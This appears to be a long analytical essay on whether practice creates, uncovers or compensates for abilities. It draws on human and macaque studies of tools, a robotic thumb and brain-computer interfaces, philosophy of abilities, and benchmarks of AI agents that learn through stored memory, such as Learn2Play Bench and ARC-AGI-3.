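Holmes and colleagues doubt that using a tool extends peripersonal space at all. They think the tool may simply draw attention to its tip. Martel and colleagues cite an experiment by Rossetti and colleagues as evidence against this. Rossetti and colleagues measured skin conductance, which rises when people expect pain, while a needle approached. After people used a tool, the response tended to increase for needles 20 and 40 centimetres from the hand, along the whole tool and not just at the tip. Training people to watch for something while they held the tool did not have this effect.

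### Changes in skill

Most of these experiments on peripersonal space did not test whether people became better at using anything. The students in Serino and colleagues' experiment had no tool to learn to use. In the wheelchair experiment, the feeling of embodiment did not match the spatial change. Only the sighted passengers' boundary moved, but the drivers agreed more strongly that the wheelchair was an extension of their body. On a scale from 0 to 7, the drivers rated that statement 4.9 on average, and the sighted passengers rated it about 3.2.

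Brown and colleagues measured both people's skill with a tool and how it affected their responses to targets near its tip. The tool was a hooked plastic tube 90 centimetres long. A hidden 229-gram weight pulled it off balance, so nobody could tell by looking at it how it would handle. Sixty students, in three groups of twenty, spent 15 minutes with the tool. The active group pointed it at targets 138 times. The passive group relaxed while the experimenter moved their arm and the tool the same number of times. The third group held the tool still. Everyone then pointed at six targets without help, and afterwards pressed a key whenever they saw a target light up, with the tip of the tool either close to the target or further away.

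| Training | Time per pointing movement | Average pointing error | Did they notice targets faster with the tool nearby? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 349 ms | 13.9 mm | Yes (327 ms, compared with 346 ms) |
| Passive | 476 ms | 13.2 mm | No |
| None | 451 ms | 18.3 mm | No |

The passive group was as precise as the active group, though much slower. Its slowness alone does not explain its precision, because the untrained group was about as slow and less precise. So people in the passive group had gained some skill with the tool from watching and feeling it move, but their perception of the space around it had not changed. The students in Serino and colleagues' study showed the spatial change without any skill.

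Brown and colleagues instead propose that people must learn to control and predict a new tool before the space around it can change. This fits the active group's results and would also explain those of the wheelchair drivers, who were still learning, but not those of the passengers, who had nothing to control.

### An extra thumb

The Third Thumb is a 3D-printed robotic thumb that straps onto the edge of the palm opposite the natural thumb. The wearer controls it with pressure sensors under the big toes. Pressing with the right toe pulls it across the hand, pressing with the left pulls it up towards the fingers, and pressing harder moves it further.

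Almost anyone can use the extra thumb at once. In *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device*, Clode, Dowdall and colleagues (2024) tested it on 596 visitors, aged 3 to 96, at a public science exhibition in London. All but four could wear and control it. The visitors had up to a minute to get used to it, then 60 seconds to move as many objects as possible into a basket. They picked up either pegs with the extra thumb alone or foam shapes with the extra thumb and the hand together. About 98% succeeded, typically taking around four seconds per object. Of the 13 who failed, ten had not used the extra thumb at all and may have misunderstood the instructions.

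This test was easy, and there was no later session to measure how much people would improve. Children under 12 did worse than older children, and Clode and colleagues say future research should find out whether more training would close such gaps. The high success rate is also partly due to the design. Clode, who designed the thumb, had tried it out at earlier public events. People already know how to press with a toe and how to pinch, so they only had to learn which toe did what. With a worse interface, some of the same people might have needed hours to learn it.

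Kieliba and colleagues followed people for longer in 2021. Scientific American reports that participants learned to use the Third Thumb to extend what the hand could do. New Atlas reports that after five days of use, brain scans showed that the natural hand's representation was reduced in the areas that control movement and process touch. Kieliba found this striking because that representation usually stays stable, even after an amputation. A week later, the scans were back to normal.

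*Against cortical reorganisation* sets a stricter standard, under which the brain has reorganised itself only if an area takes on a qualitatively new function. A reduction that disappears within a week does not obviously meet this standard. A scan that has returned to normal also does not show that the person has lost the skill.

### Fast and slow learning with a brain-computer interface

In a brain-computer interface, electrodes record a group of neurons, and a computer converts their activity into the movement of a cursor. The experimenter chooses the conversion rule, or mapping, and so knows exactly which activity would move the cursor correctly. With hands and tools, an experimenter can't easily tell which brain activity produces a movement.

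In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) used such an interface to study why some skills are harder to learn than others. Two macaques moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. The electrodes picked up 85 to 91 signals from the motor cortex, each from one neuron or a few neighbouring ones. At the start of each day, the researchers set up an intuitive mapping that the monkey could use well. Then they changed it and tested whether the monkey could regain control.

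Neurons in a network do not vary independently of one another. Two neurons that share an input, for example, tend to rise and fall together. Sadtler and colleagues found that about ten numbers were enough to describe most of the shared variation in the 85 to 91 signals. They call the set of patterns that these ten numbers can describe the intrinsic manifold. In effect, it contains the combinations of activity that the network readily produces. Leaving out the smoothing of the cursor's movement over time, the mapping had two steps:

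z = A u

v = B z

Here u is the list of 85 to 91 signals, z is the list of ten numbers, and v is the horizontal and vertical velocity of the cursor. If the researchers changed B, the monkey could regain control by using its existing patterns of activity for different directions, but if they changed A, it had to produce new combinations of activity.

An invented example with two neurons shows the difference. The two always fire at the same rate as each other, anywhere from 10 to 20 times a second. At first, the cursor moves right when their combined rate is above 30 and left when it is below. If the experimenter swaps the directions, the monkey only has to slow both neurons to move the cursor right, which it can already do. But if the cursor moves right only when the first neuron fires faster than the second, none of the monkey's existing patterns will move it right. The monkey has to learn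 to separate two neurons that have always fired together.

Sadtler compared the task to using a computer mouse that somebody has turned upside down in your hand, according to NICHD, the US child health institute. Within a single session, the monkeys regained good control when existing patterns of neural activity were enough (42 sessions), but their performance stayed poor when they needed new ones (54 sessions). The difference was clear in both animals.

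After-effects were further evidence that the monkeys had learned only the first kind. When the researchers restored the intuitive mapping, monkeys that had relearned to control the cursor with existing patterns briefly did worse, as people do when they take off prism glasses. There was no such after-effect following the other kind of session.

Sadtler and colleagues chose the two kinds of mapping to disrupt performance equally at first, so that one kind would not be harder to learn simply because it was harder to use at the start. They also matched the mappings for how far they departed from the intuitive one and how much individual neurons would have to change. The researchers therefore could not predict from first-use performance which mappings the monkeys would master that day, but they could predict it from the intrinsic manifold, which they had measured before the monkeys tried the new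 mapping.

The monkeys had failed to learn within a few hours, but Sadtler and colleagues suggested that mappings requiring new patterns might take several days of practice. Oby and colleagues (2019) tested this in *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning*. They again recorded about 90 signals, according to the University of Pittsburgh, and replaced an intuitive mapping with an unfamiliar one. The monkeys practised over several sessions with some coaching and had learned the new mapping after a week, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Brain changes when mastering new skills*. New patterns of activity had appeared that allowed them to control the cursor. Because only the recorded neurons moved the cursor, Oby and colleagues could show that the new patterns caused the new skill and did not merely accompany it.

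This is the best evidence in these experiments that practice can create an ability. The monkeys could not have mastered the mapping with the patterns they had at the start, and the patterns they needed appeared only over several days. But the intrinsic manifold is an estimate from one task on one day, and Sadtler and colleagues acknowledge that its size probably depends on what the animal is doing and perhaps on its level of skill. A monkey might therefore already produce some of the "new" patterns when it climbs or grooms. It is also uncertain how much the extra days would have achieved without the coaching.

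### From the first minute to the second week

The time an ability took to appear ranged from under two minutes with the Third Thumb to about two weeks with the macaques' rake. Monkeys that could control a cursor with existing neural patterns did so within hours, while those that needed new patterns took about a week. Sadtler and colleagues think fast learning uses the processes by which people adapt a familiar movement to changed conditions, while slow learning uses those by which people acquire a new skill.

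Physical changes in the brain can also occur over weeks of training. *Secondary somatosensory cortex of primates* describes scans of three macaques during intensive training with a rake. Grey matter in the most affected spots increased by up to 17%. The earliest changes appeared after a week, and the increase generally peaked when the animals' performance levelled off. The evidence is only a correlation in three animals, so it does not show that the growth produced the skill.

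Some abilities are present at first use but improve greatly with practice. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes a man with paralysed arms and legs who types by attempting finger movements. Electrodes in his brain record the activity, and a computer converts it into letters. He began at 30 to 40 characters a minute and reached 110 with practice. Most of the extra speed probably came from him, because the software did not become more accurate at recognising his attempted movements, even though it had more data to learn from as the sessions went on. A test in his first session would have shown that he could type, but at about a third of the speed he eventually reached.

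The benefit of practising over several days also depends on whether the interface stays the same. In an experiment described in The Scientist, Ganguly and Carmena trained the computer once, then kept both the mapping and the recorded neurons unchanged. The monkeys quickly reached full proficiency and kept it from one day to the next. Another researcher, Moritz, suggested that the brain may learn better when the computer does not keep changing its algorithm. The man who learned to type used a system that technicians recalibrated every day, but only to correct for drift in his neural signals. Learning may therefore require that the same attempt keeps producing the same result, even if the software has to change to make that happen.

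## What the human findings can and cannot imply about AI

The experiments on substitute senses, tools and brain-computer interfaces tested people and monkeys. Applying their results to AI agents takes an argument by analogy:

1. People gain some abilities only by using an interface.
2. AI agents meet new interfaces after release.
3. Like people, they can keep what they learn from using them.
4. So a test without practice understates what they will be able to do.

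The word "only" makes the first premise hard to prove. Many experiments found that people improved with use, but few ruled out that they could have learned the same thing another way. Untrained listeners did better than chance with the vOICe once someone had explained its rules, and Briscoe thinks that a passive user who knew where the camera was pointing could learn to locate objects. The best case of an ability that had to come from practice is an experiment on monkeys rather than people, in which new patterns of brain activity appeared over the course of a week.

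Some philosophers would make the premise true by definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), they think skills differ from other abilities because people need practice to develop and maintain them. This doesn't settle which abilities are skills. But the weaker claim that practice greatly improves what people can do with many interfaces is enough for the argument, and there is good evidence for it.

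The second premise is easier to accept. Customers connect agents to their own databases, programs and machines, and evaluators can't test all of these beforehand. The interfaces may not be very new, since a command line at one company works much like a command line at another. But Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, found that benchmark scores only partly predict how well models perform tasks with tools.

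Whether an agent keeps what it learns depends on its setup, and a system that keeps its memory between episodes is not interchangeable with one that loses it. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, argues that a claim about a capacity should specify what has it, when, for which tasks, and with what inputs and resources.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because an agent might keep records of every attempt and get no better. The argument also requires that AI agents improve through practice as people do, and only experiments on agents can establish that.

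Wu supports a similar warning with an argument that does not depend on an analogy with people. Two hypothetical systems have the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes, so they give identical answers to every question about which places connect and which route is shortest. Both then receive reports on all fifteen possible connections in a new environment. One makes a new map from the reports, while the other can only keep using the old one. No question about the first map could have revealed this difference. Likewise, a test of how well an agent uses familiar interfaces does not by itself show how well it would learn an unfamiliar one. Agents that do well at one may often do well at the other in practice, but an evaluator would need evidence of that.

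### Whether the agent has the capability on release day

Suppose an agent fails when it first uses a robot arm, but would succeed after an hour of practice. Does it already have that capability when it is released?

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguishes three senses in which someone is a "knower". Any human being is a knower because humans are the kind of thing that can learn. Someone who has learned grammar is a knower because they can use that knowledge at will, if nothing outside them prevents it. Someone who is using the knowledge now is a knower in the fullest sense. *Potentiality in Aristotle's Psychology and Ethics* points out that Aristotle's early work distinguished only having knowledge from using it, and that *On the Soul* added the potential to acquire it.

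A sleeping Athenian adult already knows Greek and only has to wake up to speak it, while a baby in Athens still needs years to learn it. If the agent with the robot arm is like the baby, then on release day it has only the potential to acquire the capability.

Modern philosophers make a different distinction, between general and specific abilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a trained tennis player standing at the service line with a ball and racquet has the specific ability to serve. A similar player who is miles from any court and has no racquet has only the general ability. Someone who has never played lacks even the general ability, and giving them a racquet would not change that.

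If the hour of practice reveals an ability the agent already had, the agent was like the player without a racquet, and a good prompt might have been enough. If practice creates the ability, the agent was like a beginner. If the interface is poor, the agent was like a trained player with a badly strung racquet.

Defining an ability as something one would do if one tried leaves this question open, because it sets no limit on how long one may try. The agent has the capability on release day if an hour of trying is allowed, but allowing five years would mean that most people who have never studied Russian count as able to speak it.

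In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt this definition to AI models. They count a model as "trying" to add two numbers if addition best explains its output, without assuming that the model has intentions. An evaluator can check this by changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, which should change the answer, and by rewording the question, which should not. A model instructed to reply "57" to everything gets 23 + 34 right but fails the first check.

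On one account, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. These conditions include the prompt and the scaffold, so failure with one prompt does not rule out the capability.

This raises a difficulty when an agent learns by writing notes. Suppose an agent practises for an hour, writes a page about how the robot arm works, and then reliably succeeds whenever it reads the page. If the page counts as a background condition, the agent had the capability before the page was written, because there were already suitable conditions under which it would succeed. By the same reasoning, it has every capability that good enough instructions could give it. Harding and Sharadin exclude prompts that let a model succeed by repeating what it has just read, but that doesn't exclude notes on which joint each command moves, because the agent can't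 complete the task by copying them.

The alternative is to count the notes as part of the system. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating scaffolding as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation, and they say that especially complex scaffolding can amount to a new model. The practised agent would then be a new system that did not exist on release day. They also count a model as new if its developer has trained it further. But if that training took very little computation, they accept it as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. An hour of practice might be similar evidence, though they set no threshold for what counts as very little computation.

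The Stanford Encyclopedia also distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on what someone is like internally, from wide abilities, which also depend on the surroundings. Exact duplicates share the same narrow abilities, so two copies of a model with identical weights do too, and notes can add only to their wide abilities.

Wide abilities matter to a release decision because the decision depends on what will happen in use. An evaluator can report them without settling the philosophical dispute if the report gives the details Wu asks for: the agent fails with an empty store of notes, and succeeds after an hour of practice with feedback and somewhere to save what it learns.

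### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Two agents with the same score on release day may improve at very different rates. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a high score alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, each task contributes

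skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the measure averages this over many tasks, weighted by their value. Priors are the share of the solution that the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information that it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when one combines the system's starting state with the simplest program that would have done best in training.

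Suppose two agents learn to operate a robot arm equally well, and the generalisation difficulty is the same for both. Each starts with priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.3 and the other 0.7. Efficiency here is the difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience, which is 0.4 for the first agent and 0.8 for the second, so the first is twice as efficient. After enough practice, though, both can do the same things with the arm, so efficiency matters for a release decision mainly because it affects how soon an ability will appear.

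Chollet's concept of task-specific potential is closer to how far an agent could eventually get. It is the skill of the best program a system could produce after the best possible training. Evaluators can't observe this directly because they can't try every course of training. They also can't calculate the efficiency formula exactly, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method can find that length. Chollet proposes using a computable approximation instead.

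Chollet's formal test freezes what the system has learned before scoring it. He adds that real-world evaluation involves the whole system, which keeps adapting. A pre-deployment evaluation that resets the agent before each task is closer to the frozen test.

Critics question this definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the abstract puzzles Chollet uses may measure skill at such puzzles rather than general intelligence. An evaluator who wants to know how quickly an agent will learn to use a robot arm can ignore the first objection, but the second suggests measuring learning with the arm itself.

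### Differences between human and AI practice

Unlike the people who tried Bach-y-Rita's chair, a language model may have been trained on the manual for an interface, thousands of discussions by its users, and even the test itself. Harding and Sharadin cite research finding that GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard dataset on cause and effect. A model with so much prior knowledge may do well on first use and have little to gain from practice.

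This advantage disappears if the interface is newer than the training data or has no manual. The ability to apply a rule from a manual also differs from the ability to discover one. In another of Wu's examples, a device may have any of four features (a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge), and one of six possible rules decides which devices belong to a category. If the rule is that a device must have a charge and either a trigger or a gate, anyone who knows it can sort all sixteen combinations.

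Someone who hasn't been told the rule could work it out from two well-chosen examples. A device with a gate, a charge and a shield but no trigger belongs, which eliminates four of the six rules. A device with a trigger and a gate but no charge does not belong, which eliminates a fifth. A system could sort devices perfectly and still be unable to work out the rule from these examples.

People also automatically retain some of what they learn, whereas an agent may keep nothing between sessions. The monkeys that took a week to master a new mapping could not have done so if they had forgotten everything each night. An agent that saves notes still has no counterpart to the slow learning that changes the brain, unless its weights change.

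An agent has no bodily sense of its own movements. According to Briscoe, people who move a camera know where it is partly because they can feel the position of their limbs, and partly because the brain keeps a copy of the command it sends to the muscles. An agent has something like this copy, since its past commands usually remain in its context. But it needs a sensor or camera to detect that a robot arm has slipped or met an obstacle. A display of joint angles, or another source of information about position, might largely make up for the missing bodily sense. An agent using a database doesn't need this sense, because there are no limbs to track.

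Other differences make the worry about late abilities more serious. A person can fit only an hour of practice into an hour, but a developer can run many copies of an agent at once. A simple model from Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, gives an idea of the possible gain. If a task has n separate things to learn, and each attempt reveals one of them at random, the average number of attempts needed to encounter them all is

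n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

For 100 things, this comes to about 519 attempts. An agent that makes ten attempts a day would need 52 days. A hundred copies would need about half a day if they pooled their notes, but each would still need about 52 days if they didn't. The gain will often be smaller in practice because some lessons depend on earlier ones. For example, the copies can't practise the last step of a task if none of them can get past the first.

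The other difference is that what an AI learns through practice can be copied. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a retired ski instructor who can no longer ski but may still be able to teach others how. The pupils have to practise for themselves, whereas a developer can copy one agent's notes or weights to all the others. The notes will help less if the other agents use a different interface. Copying also helps evaluators, who can take the notes from an agent in use and test what a fresh copy does with them.

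### What each explanation predicts

Practice may create an ability, uncover an existing one, or make up for a poor interface. Research on training helps predict what each would look like. However, that research mostly concerns changes to a model's weights, and agents that learn through notes may behave differently.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, say that training elicits a capability if it makes more likely something the model could already produce within a realistic number of attempts. It creates one if it brings something new within reach. In the simplest case, where training rewards good answers but keeps the model close to its original behaviour, the odds of behaviour a over behaviour b change as follows:

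new odds = old odds × exp((R_a − R_b) / β)

R_a and R_b are the rewards for the two behaviours, and a larger β holds the model closer to where it started. Suppose the model succeeds 1% of the time. If training multiplies the odds of success by ten, the model succeeds about 9% of the time. Another factor of ten brings it to 50%, and a third to 91%. The model could do the task from the start, so a sudden jump in performance is not evidence that training created a new ability. If the initial odds are effectively zero, there is nothing to amplify, and the new behaviour has to come from something else, such as a search through partial solutions or new information from the environment.

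Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation to need only a few examples. Someone who asks "What is 2 + 2?" could want the answer "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example may be enough to show which. Teaching a new ability with many parts takes longer, and each example may help more than the last as the parts combine, until the gains shrink again. Learning the required answer format brings a quick early gain and is probably the closest parallel to learning the quirks of a poor interface.

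| If practice… | Learning curve | Effect of giving documentation | Transfer to a new interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| creates an ability | Slow start, perhaps followed by faster gains; improvement continues over long practice | Helps with the facts it contains, but further practice still adds a lot | Good if the new interface needs the same ability |
| uncovers an ability | Occasional early successes, a quick rise, then little change | A short hint does nearly as much as practice | Good, perhaps after another hint |
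| makes up for a poor interface | A quick rise as the agent learns the quirks, then little change | A full description of the commands replaces most of the practice | Poor if the quirks differ, but little practice needed if the new interface is good |

The shape of the curve is the weakest of these clues. Donoway and colleagues measure how much information a model absorbs, but most evaluators plot success rates. In the odds example, the success rate also rose slowly and then faster, without any new ability.

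Documentation can also mislead us about whether an agent already had an ability. In the lunch-stealing game, a sentence stating the rule would probably replace much of the practice, even though no agent could have known the rule beforehand. Documentation therefore shows only how much of the gain from practice someone could have put into words.

If an agent practises with one interface and then does well with another that has different quirks, this is evidence that practice did more than make up for a bad set of commands. If it does poorly, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have gained a new ability that works only in the conditions where it learned it.

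A combination of tests is more informative. Suppose an agent fails in a thousand independent attempts, with and without full documentation, but succeeds 70% of the time after a week of practice, even on an interface with quite different commands. A hidden ability or an awkward interface would not easily explain that result. If full documentation alone had raised the agent's success rate to 65%, it could have replaced nearly all of the practice.

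## Experiments on AI agents that practise with fixed weights

An agent with fixed weights learns by storing something after each task and reading some of it before the next. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe this loop formally. The agent condenses each attempt, and the feedback on it, into an entry E and adds it to a memory M = {E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ}. When a new task x arrives, it selects the relevant entries, M(x), and produces the output

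y = π(x, M(x))

Here π is the language model with its fixed weights.

Suppose an agent sends command 3 to a robot arm, sees the wrist turn, and saves a note about it. The next day it needs to turn the wrist again, finds the note and sends command 3 at once. But the agent might instead misread what happened, save a rule that is too broad, fail to find the note later, or find it and ignore it.

Li and colleagues count Reflexion (2023) and Voyager (2023) among the early systems of this kind. Reflexion wrote down lessons from each attempt and read them before trying again. Voyager, which played the video game Minecraft, saved programs it could reuse as skills. A saved program repeats a procedure exactly, which saves effort but may not help when the situation has changed. A written lesson is more flexible, but the agent has to work out how to apply it each time.

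### Games with hidden rules

Li and colleagues' benchmark, Learn2Play Bench, consists of 20 text games with invented rules. At each step, the agent reads a description of the situation and a list of possible actions, picks an action, and reads the result. In one game, the agent chooses dishes for a king and has to infer his tastes from what he accepts and rejects.

A complete playthrough, called an episode, ends with a score. Agents played 15 of the games for five episodes each and the other five games, which were harder in pilot tests, for ten episodes each. They played each series of episodes three times, starting each series with no memory of the earlier ones. Li and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 100 is the best possible score, or an estimate of it where they could not prove the maximum.

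Their main measure of improvement is the learning gain:

learning gain = average of the last k scores − average of the first k scores

The learning gain is an agent's average score in its last k episodes minus its average in the first k, where k is 2 for a series of five episodes and 3 for a series of ten. An agent that scores 20, 30, 45, 60 and 70 averages 25 in its first two episodes and 65 in its last two, so its learning gain is 40 points. In the overall figure, each of the five harder games counts three times as much as each of the others.

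Eleven models played the games in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that gives a model a command line and files. Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest learning gain, at 25.2 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 23.8 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 23.0. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest, at 9.2. The results of single trials typically varied by about four points, so the order of the top three means little.

Opus 5.5 had the highest average score over all episodes (61.0) and the highest average peak (80.1), but another model had the largest learning gain. An agent that works out a game in its first episode has little left to gain, so a low learning gain can mean either that the agent learned nothing or that it learned almost everything at once. The measure also leaves out some of what an agent learns from the first episode, because it counts the second episode as part of the start.

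In ten of the games, the characters, menus or layouts change from one episode to the next while the rules stay the same, so memorising a successful list of actions helps an agent little. Li and colleagues compared how quickly scores rose in this condition and in a control where the same situation repeated. Claude Opus 5 improved by 3.5 points per episode when the situation changed and by 4.1 when it repeated. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 2.2 points per episode when the situation changed and by 4.9 when it repeated.

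One of these games shows where the difference can come from. The player has to please a series of bosses, and each boss's desk gives clues to what that boss likes. By the tenth episode, Opus 5 had learned what the clues meant, so it could often choose well for a boss it had never met, and it scored 137. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch, which used up actions, and it scored 67.

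### Keeping full records or summaries

Besides comparing keeping full records with carrying nothing over, Li and colleagues tested four ways of processing experience before storing it, each with three models. These comparisons used simpler scaffolds than OpenCode.

| What the agent carried over | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 | −0.1 |
| Full records of earlier episodes | +16.9 | +11.4 | +5.9 |
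| Lessons written after each episode (Reflexion) | +14.8 | +11.6 | +3.6 |
| Reusable reasoning lessons from successes and failures (ReasoningBank) | +8.3 | +12.3 | −0.4 |
| A revised prompt and a program that extracts the state of the game (EvoTest) | +1.8 | +9.4 | +7.4 |
| Procedures taken from successful episodes only (Agent Workflow Memory) | +4.8 | +0.7 | −2.9 |

Full records gave the largest gain with Kimi K3 and the largest average gain across the three models. With Opus 5, two of the summary methods did just as well, and GPT-5 Mini gained slightly more with EvoTest. Some methods also performed better overall than their low gains suggest. Kimi K3 averaged 48.0 over all episodes with both EvoTest and full records, so with EvoTest it probably did better early on and then improved little.

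A summary can do harm because the agent writes it when it still knows little. In a game about making gems, an agent using EvoTest tried to fuse jade with opal and got slag. An earlier prompt recorded only that this fusion had failed, but the prompt for the fifth episode ruled out any fusion of second- or third-level gems. This rule covered combinations the agent had not tried, one of which would have worked. An agent with the full record could have seen that the rule rested on a single failure.

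Li and colleagues caution that this case does not establish why full records did better overall. An agent may also fail to check the evidence it has. In the same game, Opus 5 in OpenCode still had access to its earlier experience, but after one failed fusion it too concluded that it should never combine third-level gems, and it kept repeating the recipes it knew.

Agent Workflow Memory did worst with two of the three models. It discards failed episodes, which may be the only evidence about a rule in an unfamiliar game.

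With full records, Kimi K3 read about 1.26 million tokens (the pieces of words that models process) per episode, compared with 0.38 million with Reflexion. Opus 5 cost an estimated $3.09 per episode with full records and $0.79 with Reflexion. When the records no longer fitted into the model's context, the scaffold dropped the oldest. Testing over only five or ten episodes favours full records. After several hundred, an agent would have to summarise its records or select from them, and these experiments do not show which way of doing so would work best.

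### Comparison with people

Li and colleagues also recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game. The students used the same interface, without AI tools or code. The best student in each game reached a peak of 84.3 on average, compared with 81.8 for the best agent, Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold.

This comparison favours people because it sets the best of more than 20 students against an agent's average over three trials. Students averaged a peak of 43.6 and a learning gain of 10.4 points, less than half the gain of Opus 5.5 or Astra. So the best agents learned these games much better than a typical student and nearly as well as the best one.

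The strongest students seem to have explored more than the agents. Li and colleagues measured how similar the actions in each episode were to those in the previous one, on a scale where 1 means identical. The top three students in each game averaged 0.54 and agents based on Opus 5 averaged 0.66. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time and the agents 22%. The figure for students is based on only 39 drops, so the difference could be due to chance.

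People had a different weakness. In a game that requires testing a machine and predicting its output, one of the two best students tested less and less, making 40 tests in the first episode, 17 in each of the next two, one in the fourth and none in the fifth. Opus 5 wrote programs to search for the machine's rule and check that no other rule would fit, and it scored 100 in its last two episodes.

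### Unfamiliar games without instructions

The agents in Learn2Play Bench knew their goal and could read a description of every action. Agents playing ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, get neither the goal nor the descriptions. The foundation is a nonprofit co-founded by François Chollet. Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, without words or numbers (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player has up to five keys, an undo key and the ability to select a cell, and has to discover what these controls do and how to win.

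Every game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. Practice here means playing the earlier levels of the same game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed it without having seen it before.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is roughly

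(actions a person needs ÷ actions the agent needs)²

with a cap for agents that are much faster than people. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. The foundation stops an agent on a level once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline.

In March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.4%, GPT-5.4 at 0.2% and Grok 4.20 at 0.1%.

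The foundation later studied 160 recordings of the next two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes agents that completed a level without learning the game. In one case, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions by acting on the mistaken belief that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. Opus carried the same belief into the second level, which required the player to match shapes and push them, and never recovered.

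OpenAI suspected that the foundation's scaffold was part of the problem. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, which it published in July 2026, describes what information its model GPT-5.6 Sol had available while playing. The model reasons in private before it acts, but the scaffold deleted that reasoning after every action. This left the model with only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work the game out again at each turn.

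The scaffold also discarded the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the history could hold at most about 42 pictures. The model would therefore lose its earliest observations within a few dozen moves.

OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the private reasoning and replacing the cut-off with compaction, which condenses the model's long history into a summary so that it can continue. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own model. It did not report a separate score for each setting, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

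In September, the foundation ran its own comparison, testing GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds on 55 games that it keeps from the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold, in which the model carries forward the notes it selects. The best score was 99.9% with the second scaffold, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long histories.

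Those two figures were measured at different reasoning effort settings, which control how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Comparing results at the same setting is more informative.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
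| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The difference between the scaffolds was 45 points at high effort and 80 at low effort. More effort mostly helped under the standard scaffold, perhaps because the model had to reconstruct so much at each turn, but hardly mattered under the other. ARC Prize reports that each figure comes from a single run, so small differences, such as 98.4% versus 99.9%, are not meaningful. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain a difference of 36 points or more at all six settings.

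### Why the two scaffolds gave different results

Both conditions used the same model, weights and games, and the foundation by default does not let models run code or search the web. The conditions differed mainly in how much of its own past the model could use, so the comparison is good evidence that carrying over information from its past matters, even within a single game.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice, because both scaffolds carried something over from earlier levels. A better test would include a condition in which the model started each level knowing nothing of the previous ones. The scaffolds also differed in more than how much they kept. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning left in the conversation, so the standard scaffold put Astra in conditions unlike those it was trained in. A long, uncondensed history can also make a model perform slightly worse,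 even when it contains everything the model needs.

Without reasoning effort, the second scaffold still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If that setting really switches off the model's private reasoning, the scaffold had no reasoning to preserve, so this improvement must have come from something else, most likely a fuller record of the game.

The score can also exaggerate a difference because it squares the number of actions. An agent that completed every level but needed 26% more actions than a person would score only 63%, about what Astra scored at maximum effort. But slower play is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The 80 public and non-public games and six effort settings make 480 combinations, if the foundation ran them all, and Astra solved the game with both scaffolds in only 167 of them. Since it scored nearly 100% on the non-public games with the second scaffold, it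 must often have failed to finish with the standard one.

Astra at maximum effort also learned faster than people when its reasoning was preserved. It needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand that it made up for each game.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then one to fight, and then one to predict where moving patrols would go. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what happened. Voyager took the same approach, except that Astra built its collection of skills while learning a single game.

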